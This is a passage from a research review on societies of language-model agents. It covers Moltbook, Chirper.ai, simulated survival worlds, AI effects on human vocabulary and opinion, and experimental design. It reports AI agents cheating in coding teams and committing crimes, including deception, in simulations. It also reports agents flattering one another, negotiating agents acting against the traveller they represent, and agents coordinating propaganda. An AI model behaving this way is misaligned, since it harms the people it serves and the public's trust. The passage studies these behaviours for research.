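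Ning Li collected 226,938 posts from the first two weeks and classified the 9,838 agents with at least five. Agents below 0.5 counted as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced:

| Classification | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These are shares of agents, not of posts, and they leave out the 82 per cent of accounts that posted fewer than five times.

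The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. The schedule determines when an agent looks at the site, but the agent then decides whether to post. If it posts with probability p at each regular check, the coefficient is

√(1 − p).

An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them. Interruptions can raise the score even more. An agent that posted 20 times, every four hours except for one gap of 44 hours, would score about 1.5 and be classified as human-influenced. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours in the middle of the study, so the result depends heavily on whether the calculation excluded that gap.

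Ning Li uses the outage as the main check on the method. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular agents have more attentive owners, though not that the owners dictated their posts. However, the paper contradicts this result elsewhere by describing the agents on a schedule as returning before the human-operated ones. It also dates the restart to 3 February, but 44 hours after the shutdown would be 2 February, when Li, Li and Zhou recorded heavy activity. If the six hours were counted from the wrong day, the check fails. Promotional language and the characteristics of the owner's account, two other possible signs of human involvement, had no detectable relationship with timing.

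The study also traced six subjects that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a lobster-themed religion and manifestos against humanity. No clearly autonomous agent was the first to post about any of them. But Ning Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. If only 15.3 per cent of agents count as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time. One of the six subjects, the habit of writing about "my human", came from the suggestions in SKILL.md.

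The evidence for human involvement is better in some individual cases. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged a viral post in which an agent seemed to rally others to develop a secret language. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of Ning Li's data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. Two of the four wrote about 18 per cent of all the comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data. A script that comments on everything is unlikely to adopt other agents' ideas, so accounts like these make a platform look less social than its ordinary agents may be.

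Scripts may also help to explain why so few agents return a comment. Ning Li found that only 1.09 per cent of links between commenters and authors ran in both directions, and MoltNet put the figure at 2.9 per cent. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) finds Moltbook less coherent and less reciprocal than Reddit.

The share of activity on Moltbook that people directed is therefore still unknown. It was clearly substantial in the first weeks, but 54.8 per cent is not a reliable estimate. Measuring it directly would require agents whose owners had recorded every instruction they gave.

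### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai avoids some of these problems because owners write only an agent's character description, or backstory. Hashemi and Macy also had more than a year of data, which gives slow changes much more time to appear.

Similar agents tended to connect. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent whose posts resembled their own as a comparison with random agents would predict. Their posts were already similar when they first followed each other, so later influence can't explain the result.

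Connected agents then became about six times more similar over a year. Similarity also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, and agents' posts drifted away from their backstories. Hashemi and Macy see this as consistent with social influence, like the convergence of models in conversation, but they call their study descriptive, not causal.

Alternatively, all the agents may have been becoming more alike, whether or not they followed each other. There is some reason to suspect this, since the posts in the study became easier for detection software to recognise as AI-written over time. Changes to the platform's pool of models could have the same effect. Comparing connected pairs of agents with unconnected pairs of the same age would help, though separating influence from homophily is a more general problem.

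Toxic language was common and spread across many accounts. About 31 per cent of agents wrote at least one post that an automated classifier rated as toxic, and these posts often targeted humans. Toxic agents followed one another slightly more than expected by chance, but less than toxic people do on human networks. Four-fifths of toxic agents got slightly more engagement for their non-toxic posts than for their toxic ones.

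Hashemi and Macy also asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of these posts again. Agents that first had to consider the harm it might do were 43 per cent less willing. The experiment measured only what the agents said they would do.

The Chirper.ai and Moltbook results don't necessarily conflict. Twelve days may be too short for neighbours to grow noticeably more alike. Li, Li and Zhou also studied the effect of single comments, whereas an agent on Chirper.ai can follow the same accounts for months.

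### Simulated worlds that ran for 15 days

A simulation can run for weeks without owners interfering. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, the results of which the company Emergence AI published in summer 2026. Four of the worlds each ran on a single model and the fifth mixed them, but all had the same rules and starting prompts. Agents had to gather energy from a limited supply to survive, and they were not allowed to steal, use violence, commit arson, deceive or hoard. They could pass proposals at town hall meetings with 70 per cent of the vote.

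| World | Recorded crimes | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | Lasted all 15 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Lasted all 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within a week |
| Mixed | A medium level of violence | 3 of 10 agents survived |

The crime totals are misleading because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. The Gemini and Grok worlds both had about 46 crimes a day, but the Gemini agents also built a working government and stayed alive. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful but died because they didn't do what they needed to survive, so a low crime count alone doesn't mean a society works.

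The mixed world is the most relevant to influence because Claude agents committed crimes when they lived with other models but none when they lived only with each other. This fits the evidence from coding teams that a model which behaves well alone may not do so in a group. The Claude agents could have been copying their neighbours, defending themselves or competing for energy that others had taken, and the crime counts aren't enough to determine which.

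Each world is also a single observation, however many agents and days it contains, and El and colleagues showed with their reruns how much chance can matter. Running each world several times would show how much of the difference between the worlds comes from the models rather than chance.

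## Effects on human language and opinion

Agents can influence people through conversation, published text, networks that both share, and decisions that people leave to them. Researchers have measured changes in the words people use. Most of the evidence on shared networks and much of the evidence on public opinion come from simulations, and some of the worst outcomes are still conjecture.

### What people pick up during a conversation

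Users adapt their wording to ChatGPT's, though less than ChatGPT adapts to theirs. Blevins found this in a sample of up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share. The study also compared the English conversations with two collections of human dialogue to test whether people adapt more to ChatGPT than to another person.

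| Speaker | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, replying to users | 6.8 | 44.2 |
| Users, replying to ChatGPT | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| People in everyday conversations | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| People giving or getting technical support | 2.0–2.2 | 10.3–10.4 |

The figures show how much more often a speaker uses a word when the other speaker has just used it, in percentage points above the speaker's usual rate. By this measure, people adapt to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other, though the comparison with human dialogue exists only for English. In all eight languages, ChatGPT's score for function words was about two to three times its users' score.

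Negation was an exception. Users were 8.1 points more likely to use words such as "not" after ChatGPT had used one, while the human collections showed no significant effect. The everyday conversations are an imperfect baseline because they were written for learners of English, and one author may have written both sides. The technical support conversations don't have this problem, and people in them adapted slightly less than ChatGPT's users did.

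Other studies find that the effect depends on the task and on what people believe about their partner. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that users adapted little overall to a chatbot's style in short navigation tasks, although they did match some features, such as pronouns and expressions of time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research in which people matched a partner's vocabulary more closely when they believed the partner was a computer.

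In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for slower changes in the complexity of people's sentences. They used four measures, including the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure and the distance between grammatically linked words. They divided each dialogue into eight phases and counted the dialogues in which the gap in complexity between the two speakers narrowed, then repeated this after shuffling the turns.

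The gap between the speakers on a measure combining length and depth narrowed in 76 per cent of 50 conversations in which one person explained a board game to another, compared with 48 per cent after shuffling. In 7,850 English conversations between people and various models, it narrowed in 41 per cent, compared with 47 per cent after shuffling. None of the four measures showed convergence between people and models in English or German.

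Two large collections of everyday human conversation also showed hardly any convergence, so the type of conversation may matter more than the partner, and the result doesn't establish that people treat models differently. The researchers also counted a collection as converging if any of the four measures passed a 10 per cent significance test. If the measures were independent, at least one would pass by chance about 34 per cent of the time.

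A second analysis compared the speakers' profiles on all four measures together and found that people and models did grow more alike. For example, one speaker's longer sentences might go with the other's deeper ones. The German result disappeared when the researchers excluded shorter dialogues. The analysis also can't show which speaker changed, and it may have been mostly the model, since models adapt readily.

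### Words that outlast the conversation

Adopting a conversation partner's words for a few minutes would have little effect on human language if people then went back to their own. A later revision of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) added an experiment to test whether people keep using the words afterwards. In it, 496 people played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the software randomly chose which one the chatbot would use.

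When participants described pictures aloud during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because the choice of word was random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment does not show that a chatbot has more influence than a person would, since nobody played with a human partner. It also does not show whether an unfamiliar word would last for months, since the participants already knew both words and three minutes is a short time.

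### "Delve" in unscripted speech

Yakura and colleagues studied podcasts for evidence over months and years. Speakers in an unscripted conversation have to produce the words themselves, whereas writers can paste in a chatbot's sentence without adopting its vocabulary. The researchers used software to select 824,634 episodes of spontaneous English conversation published between 2017 and April 2026. They also had GPT models edit older human texts to find which words the models add most often.

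To separate ChatGPT's influence from other trends, the researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of the frequencies of other words, in this case ones that GPT models neither favour nor avoid. They chose the weights so that the average followed the same path as the word's own frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

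Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the number of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than the synthetic control predicted. The rise was about 32 per cent in education podcasts, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and about 31 per cent in business podcasts. Sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell to 15 per cent below the control in science and technology and 30 per cent below in business. By then the word had become well known as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. Speakers may have been avoiding it, hearing it less often, or both. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls.

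Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, and two became clearly less common. The favoured words showed no rise when the researchers tested 28 earlier months as false release dates. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had just picked up words already becoming fashionable.

The software that separated spontaneous from scripted speech was right about 90 per cent of the time, so some scripted episodes remain. Hosts could have written those scripts with ChatGPT after 2022, which would account for part of the rise. Speakers may also have learned the words from other people or from articles. ChatGPT would still be the original source, but we can't tell from the podcasts how much of its influence came through direct conversation with it.

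Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 20 words associated with AI with 87 ordinary synonyms, such as "explore" for "delve", in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. The AI-associated words rose in frequency by a weighted average of about 23 per cent, and the synonyms by about 3 per cent. Only five of the 20 rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly.

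The rise may partly reflect changes in the podcasts' topics. Use of "align" rose by 37 per cent, but AI alignment also became a much more common subject in these years. Lex Fridman's podcast grew from 21 to 31 per cent of the words in the data, so a difference between that show and the others could look like a change over time. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

### Changes in writing

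The changes in writing are larger but harder to interpret, because models wrote some of the text. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 and, by late that year, had helped write about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 13 per cent of the words in a shared scientific vocabulary of about 72,000 had changed significantly in frequency since ChatGPT's release. To separate style from subject matter, the study compared these words with those that models add or remove when they paraphrase older papers. The words that appeared in both groups were almost all general words, not technical terms. Models therefore seem to explain part of the change in style, while new research topics explain other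 changes.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, points out that a shift in vocabulary can reflect changes in who is writing as well as in how they write.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked beyond English and scientific writing to news in 34 languages. GPT-4.1 mini completed up to 100,000 half-sentences per language from news articles published before ChatGPT's release, and Juzek compared its completions with the originals to find the 20 words it overused most. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, these words became 15.1 per cent more common in real news on average, while words that the model and people used equally often became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

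These measurements are of published news, so the increase could come from journalists adopting the words themselves or from newsrooms using chatbots.

### From vocabulary to opinion

There is less evidence about whether language models change people's opinions than about whether they change people's vocabulary. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe a 2023 experiment in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate. The model changed both the arguments participants made and the views they reported afterwards. But this effect was on individuals after one session, and it does not establish that models can cause a lasting change in public opinion.

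*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one way language models could entrench their users' beliefs. A model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them, and each user takes the answer as independent support for what they already thought. The model then learns from its users' increased confidence, so the model and its users all count the same evidence several times.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people consult one AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. After a trip from the AI to all the people and back, the recycled confidence is multiplied by

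(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. With weights of 0.2, the factor is 4, so the recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a false value.

The result depends heavily on the AI treating each user as another source of evidence. Real developers don't add up their users' confidence this way, and people also check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such checks could prevent lock-in.

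They also simulated the process with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 nano. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", which ran on the same model and summarised the agents' opinions. On one question, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, two opposing camps merged into a narrow range of opinion after 200 rounds. The instructions specified how much the agents should trust the authority, so the simulation shows the possible effects of such trust but not whether people have it.

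Their only evidence from real use comes from WildChat. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new GPT versions came out, and stayed lower. In other cases variety increased. These changes could also occur because a new version attracts different users or is useful for different tasks. What people ask a chatbot about is also only indirect evidence of what they believe.

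### Networks of people and agents

On a social network, agents could influence people who never use a chatbot. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues published the main study of this in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. Its preprint was titled *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*.

The Russian newspaper report *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (Век, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave five language models the same choices that people had faced in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people judged energy policies after learning how many others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their contacts used. The models generally needed less support from others than people did before they agreed.

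The researchers then put artificial agents into 18 friendship networks of American teenagers and ran 155,520 simulations. The more agents a network contained, the further a behaviour spread. Even a relatively small share of agents could increase the final number of adopters, though the researchers give no percentage at which the spread changed.

A single agent can determine whether a behavior spreads through a group. Suppose five people would adopt an app once 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4 of the others have it. The first two adopt it, but the spread stops there because the rest need at least three adopters. If an agent that needs only two replaces one of the people who need three, the agent adopts the app, followed by the remaining two people. The same replacement would change nothing in a group that was already going to adopt the app, or in one where nobody goes first, so the share of agents needed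 to change the outcome depends on the network.

The models' answers to the survey questions were measured, but these spreading effects were simulated, and no agents joined a real network. If people paid less attention to contacts they knew to be artificial, agents would have less effect on them.

The same process could create a false consensus if people can't tell which accounts are artificial. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes research in which agents coordinated propaganda without human direction. It also warns that such networks could make fringe views look mainstream, though this effect on public opinion is conjecture.

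Agents can also affect people who never see their messages. If an agent booking a hotel room for a traveller started acting as the hotel instead, as some did in Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, the traveller might pay more without knowing why. An agent that follows the majority could choose a popular product for its user, and that purchase would make the product look even more popular. These effects on people are conjecture, since the experiments measured only what the agents did.

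### When a model's error returns as training data

Lai and colleagues describe a scenario in which people repeat a model's falsehood online and a later model learns it from their posts. They did not test this scenario, but two cases since then show parts of it.

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

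Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded that models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. A software engineer quoted by Retraction Watch (2025) speculated that an AI model had put it into machine-generated text that others then copied, but nobody has shown this for a particular paper.

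In the second case, the false information was planted deliberately. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg published two blog posts and two obviously fake research reports about an invented eye condition, "bixonimania". By that April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists also cited the fake reports. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* notes that one of the papers citing them, in the journal Cureus, was later retracted.

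| Link in the loop | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A model states a falsehood as fact | Chatbots described bixonimania as real | Observed |
| People repeat the falsehood after a model tells them | Scientists cited the fake reports, but may not have found them through a chatbot | Plausible |
| The falsehood enters training data | Newer models complete old passages with "vegetative electron microscopy" | Inferred |
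| A later model repeats it | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced the phrase | Observed |
| A model's own invention completes the whole loop | Neither case, since people or scanning software made the first error | Conjectured |

Model collapse requires training, but the bixonimania case may not have involved any. A few months is a short time to train and release a model, and some of the chatbots could have found the posts by searching the web. Liapis and Panagopoulos similarly argue that people and institutions can adopt a model's phrases and pass them on even if no developer trains a model on the results.

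### Moderation, ideas and variety

Lai and colleagues also think societies of agents could benefit people. They propose, for example, that agents could moderate one another, with well-behaved agents resisting bad behaviour and alerting human overseers to it. The best experimental support comes from Vaid's coding teams, where early warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating. Lai and colleagues' own game offers weaker support.

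*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* adds some evidence from Moltbook, covering almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts attracted many more replies than other posts, but most replies to negative content were neutral. Neutral replies could keep arguments from escalating. They may also just reflect the even tone that developers train into models, and a calm reply to a false or dangerous post doesn't necessarily correct it. Lai and colleagues found their own agents relentlessly positive, sometimes to the point of flattery, which is a poor quality in a moderator. None of this evidence measures whether people are better off.

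The other proposed benefit is a wider range of ideas. Lai and colleagues tested this only on agents, but Liapis and Panagopoulos summarise experiments with people which suggest that AI can help individual writers while making writing less varied across the group. In one experiment, writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. In another, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

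It is less certain whether human language as a whole is becoming more uniform. Juzek found that GPT-4.1 mini overused verbs meaning "emphasise" in 24 of the 34 languages, so one model's habits could push many languages in the same direction. But a favoured word can become more common without replacing others. In the podcasts, words that GPT models avoid did not become rarer. Juzek also cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence that articles were becoming more alike.

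## What research would be needed

Researchers have published several agendas for studying societies of language models. They agree that testing one agent at a time isn't enough, but differ on how closely to control a society and on whether to look first for benefits or for dangers. All of these agendas also face the problem that two agents may end up alike because they influenced each other or just because they run on the same model, and few existing studies can distinguish the two.

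### Four agendas

Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024 to study how free-formed collectives develop, how people could use them and what risks they carry. They saw four obstacles to studying how collectives develop. Large groups need a lot of computing power and long contexts. Researchers don't know which conditions lead agents to organise themselves well. Groups that mix different models might be more inventive, but their members might also deceive or discriminate against one another. Finally, developers train models to be positive, and Lai and colleagues suspect that this makes agents communicate less efficiently. Some conflict helps human organisations innovate, so they ask whether agents should learn to be nice through training or through relationships they have come to trust.

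Lee and colleagues require a society to have four properties, and they want to build societies in which researchers can adjust each one. To adjust autonomy, for example, researchers might change how many actions an agent can take or how often the platform audits it. The settings also have to be balanced, because very strict rules leave agents no room to develop behaviour of their own, while a very complex society makes causes hard to trace. The system must also keep working when its members behave in ways that could disrupt it. A rule for taking turns may work with a few agents but fail with thousands if some of them learn to flood the channel.

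*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the charity Cooperative AI Foundation, starts with three things that could go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market, may collude. The report recommends testing agents together, monitoring whole networks and checking simulations against real deployments. Running thousands of copies of the best models would cost too much, so it suggests fine-tuning smaller models to stand in for them. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they say almost nothing about the possible benefits.

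Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, borrow from an old dispute in psychology about whether character or situation determines what people do. For an agent, character is what the model learned in training and situation is its context. They want benchmarks that vary training and context separately, and a "sociology of machines" that starts from theories of human society without assuming that agents will fit them. James Evans co-wrote both this agenda and Lai and colleagues'.

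The main disagreement is about control. Lai and colleagues want people to design as little as possible and hope that agents will develop good norms by themselves. Lee and colleagues think that a society needs rules and that researchers need to be able to change them. An experimenter can combine these aims by controlling which agents meet and letting them decide what to talk about.

Some critics doubt that the field needs new theory. According to Ferrarotti and colleagues, La Malfa and others argued in a 2025 paper that language models have no native social behaviour and that developers should train them together with other agents, following established research on multi-agent systems. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that people are already deploying groups of agents, however those agents were trained, so somebody has to study what the groups do.

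*Conversable Complexity* (2026) treats collectives of agents as material for research on artificial life, with the advantage that researchers can question the agents in plain language. The agents' answers are useful for finding hypotheses but are poor evidence of causes. In Vaid's experiments, agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the team had accepted it, but Vaid gave more weight to the experiments that changed the label, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

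### Which questions from 2024 have answers

| Question raised by Lai and colleagues | Evidence since then | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers study very large groups? | Simulations of 10,000 agents from recorded responses; data from Moltbook | For simple choices, yes; free conversation is still expensive |
| Do mixed groups behave differently? | They are more varied, and stronger models tend to set the conventions | Partly; little is known about deception between different models |
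| Does trained positivity hold groups back? | Flattery spreads from model to model in debates | Mostly open |
| Does bad behaviour spread only after several examples? | One accepted cheat was usually enough in coding teams | For this kind of cheating, no |
| Can a group restrain its own members? | Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating | Partly; the effect of a friendly history is uncertain |
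| Do groups widen the range of ideas? | Discussion often narrows it | Doubtful |

The best-controlled evidence on the last question comes from Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. They gave 25 agents views on a contested topic, spread evenly from one side to the other, and had the agents discuss it for ten rounds. They used three small open models, four topics and three kinds of network. They also ran a solo version of every group, in which the same agents started from the same first-round texts but afterwards reread only their own replies.

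In 98 of 108 comparisons, opinions ended up less varied in the group run than in the solo run. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that still held a view was on the same side. But the variance of opinions also fell by 44 per cent on average in the solo runs, where agents had nobody to influence them. Without the solo runs, this fall would have looked like an effect of discussion.

The 108 group runs are compared with only 36 solo runs, so they are not 108 independent comparisons. The study tested whether discussion removes differences that a prompt has created. It didn't test Lai and colleagues' claim that a shared history creates new differences between agents that began identical.

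### Five reasons why agents may be alike

Suppose two agents on Moltbook write in the same clipped style and praise the same cryptocurrency. One may have copied the other. They may have started replying to each other because they were already similar (homophily). They may run on the same model or share a prompt template. Or one person may own both agents and tell them what to post.

All five explanations fit the same snapshot, and following the agents over time only helps a little. If the company behind a model updates it, all the agents that run on it may change in the same week, as if an idea had spread among them. Ferrarotti and colleagues' notation shows a further difficulty. They write an agent's next state as

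hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1)),

where e is what the agent observes in its environment and d is what it receives from the others. But d depends on the current states of all the agents, including agent i. Every agent is therefore both a cause and an effect, which breaks the usual assumption that treating one subject leaves the others alone.

Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas proved that observational data on a network generally can't separate influence from homophily. When the traits that bring agents together are unobserved, a researcher may only be able to put bounds on the size of the influence, as *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (2026) does.

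Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, tried to determine whether agents on Moltbook adapt to their forums or join forums that already suit them, using 100 days of posts from 42 forums. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and significantly less alike in eight, while the forums taken together became more varied. Agents that were active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not grow more alike. Newcomers, however, seemed to fit in from the start, as their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they joined and 0.34 to a random other forum. Li and colleagues conclude that forums attract and keep agents that already suit them, and don't change them much.

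The result for long-standing agents is good evidence against slow adaptation. The result for newcomers is weaker, because the software shows an agent part of the site before its first post, so the agent may already have adapted by the time it writes. It may also have picked a subject to suit the forum. Li and colleagues found that agents' public profiles explain only 5.6 per cent of the variation in how well first posts fit, but their data don't include the agents' full prompts. A better test would have newcomers write something before they see any forum, then assign each one to a forum at random.

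### An experiment to separate the causes

In a laboratory, no owners give the models instructions, which leaves four explanations. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) already describes much of the experiment needed to test them. The researchers gave eight copies of a Qwen model private notes on how to divide a budget. In some groups, the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. In others, each copy wrote to itself equally often, and in the rest, the copies did nothing further. Every copy answered ten personality questions before and after, and the researchers added up the changes on five traits, each scored from 1 to 5.

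| What the agents did | Average change, community grants | Average change, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Received notes only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Received notes and wrote alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Received notes and talked to others | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the change to interaction, because agents that talked changed by about 0.9 more than agents that only had notes. But writing alone produced about three-quarters of this difference, and the rest, 0.23 in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, was not statistically significant. A long history of any kind seems to have changed the answers, and it is still unclear how much a partner adds.

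A fuller experiment could use 50 matched sets of societies, each society with 20 agents. Within a set, the societies would start with the same agents and the same first-round texts. Software would randomly give each agent one of three companies' models and one of several prompts, so that some pairs shared both, some shared one and some shared neither. It would then assign each society in the set to a different condition:

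- *Isolated.* Agents write alone, as often as the others talk.
- *Replayed.* Each agent receives messages that a partner wrote earlier in another society. The partner can't respond to it.
- *Live, assigned.* Agents talk to partners that the software picks at random.
- *Live, chosen.* Agents pick their own partners.

At the end, all agents would do new tasks, and the researchers would measure how similar each agent's answers were to its partner's. In the isolated condition, they would use the agent that would have been its partner. Here are some invented results. In the last three rows, both agents share a model and a prompt:

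| Pair | Similarity | Increase | Likely cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, different models and prompts | 0.50 | – | – |
| Isolated, same prompt | 0.56 | 0.06 | Shared prompt |
| Isolated, same prompt and model | 0.70 | 0.14 | Shared model |
| Replayed messages | 0.74 | 0.04 | Reading the partner's text |
| Live, assigned partner | 0.79 | 0.05 | Exchange in both directions |
| Live, chosen partner | 0.83 | 0.04 | Choice of partner |

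An observer who saw only the first and last rows might attribute the whole difference of 0.33 to influence, although reading and exchange account for only 0.09 of it. The increases needn't add up so neatly, and copies of one model may influence each other more easily than different models do, so the researchers should report results for every combination. The last increase needs a further check, because agents may choose partners that already resemble them, or they may be more open to partners they have chosen. Measuring how similar the agents are before their first conversation would help to distinguish these explanations.

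Influence can also spread beyond pairs of agents. To track this, researchers could give one randomly selected agent in each live society a harmless habit, such as signing off with an invented word. If other agents then started using the word, neither training nor homophily could explain it.

The replayed messages should come from real agents. Vaid's agents copied cheats written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Vaid also showed agents the same cheat under two labels. They copied it in 84 of 84 cases when it was labeled a teammate's work and in 72 of 84 when it was labeled their own earlier attempt, so most of the effect did not depend on the cheat coming from someone else.

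### Why the society is the unit of analysis

Fifty societies of 20 agents contain 1,000 agents but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations, because agents that have talked to one another tend to be alike. The naming game is the extreme case. Once all 24 agents in a group use the same letter, asking a second agent adds no information.

The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between societies and not within them. With n agents in each society, the design effect is

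1 + (n − 1)ρ.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same formula for repeated judgements by one model and divides the number of observations by the design effect to get the effective number. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 1,000 agents provide about as much information as 149 independent ones.

| Societies | Agents in each | Total agents | Design effect | Effective number |
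|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 60.7 | 165 |

Making each of the 50 societies ten times as large raises the effective number only from 149 to 165. It can never exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many agents the researchers add. Many small societies therefore give more information per agent than a few large ones, though only for questions where size doesn't matter. Group size can change which convention the agents adopt, so a study of large societies still has to run several of them.

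The correlation is sometimes much lower than 0.3. Zheng and colleagues' estimates ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, and the highest gives a design effect of about 1.9 for groups of eight. Researchers can't know the correlation in advance or estimate it from a single society, such as Lai and colleagues' cocktail party. Vaid's 12 networks of 256 agents provide at most 12 observations on the effect of network shape, which is one reason that comparison had so little power. Individual agents can be the unit of analysis when each one sees a planted record and never meets the others, as in many of Vaid's other experiments.

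Some researchers already repeat whole simulations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, differing only in their random seeds, and compares them with 30 periods from a real site.

To decide how many societies to run, researchers can calculate the smallest effect that they would detect 80 per cent of the time. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives the formula for paired comparisons:

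smallest detectable effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) · s/√n.

Here n is the number of pairs, s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and the two t-values come from standard tables. With 50 pairs of societies, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.40 standard deviations. With 12 pairs it is 0.89, so a study of that size could reliably detect only a large effect.

### Measures of language, behaviour and structure

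Researchers measuring the similarity of models' language need to compare their scores with a baseline from unrelated speakers, as in Kandra and colleagues' study of grammar, and to hold message length constant.

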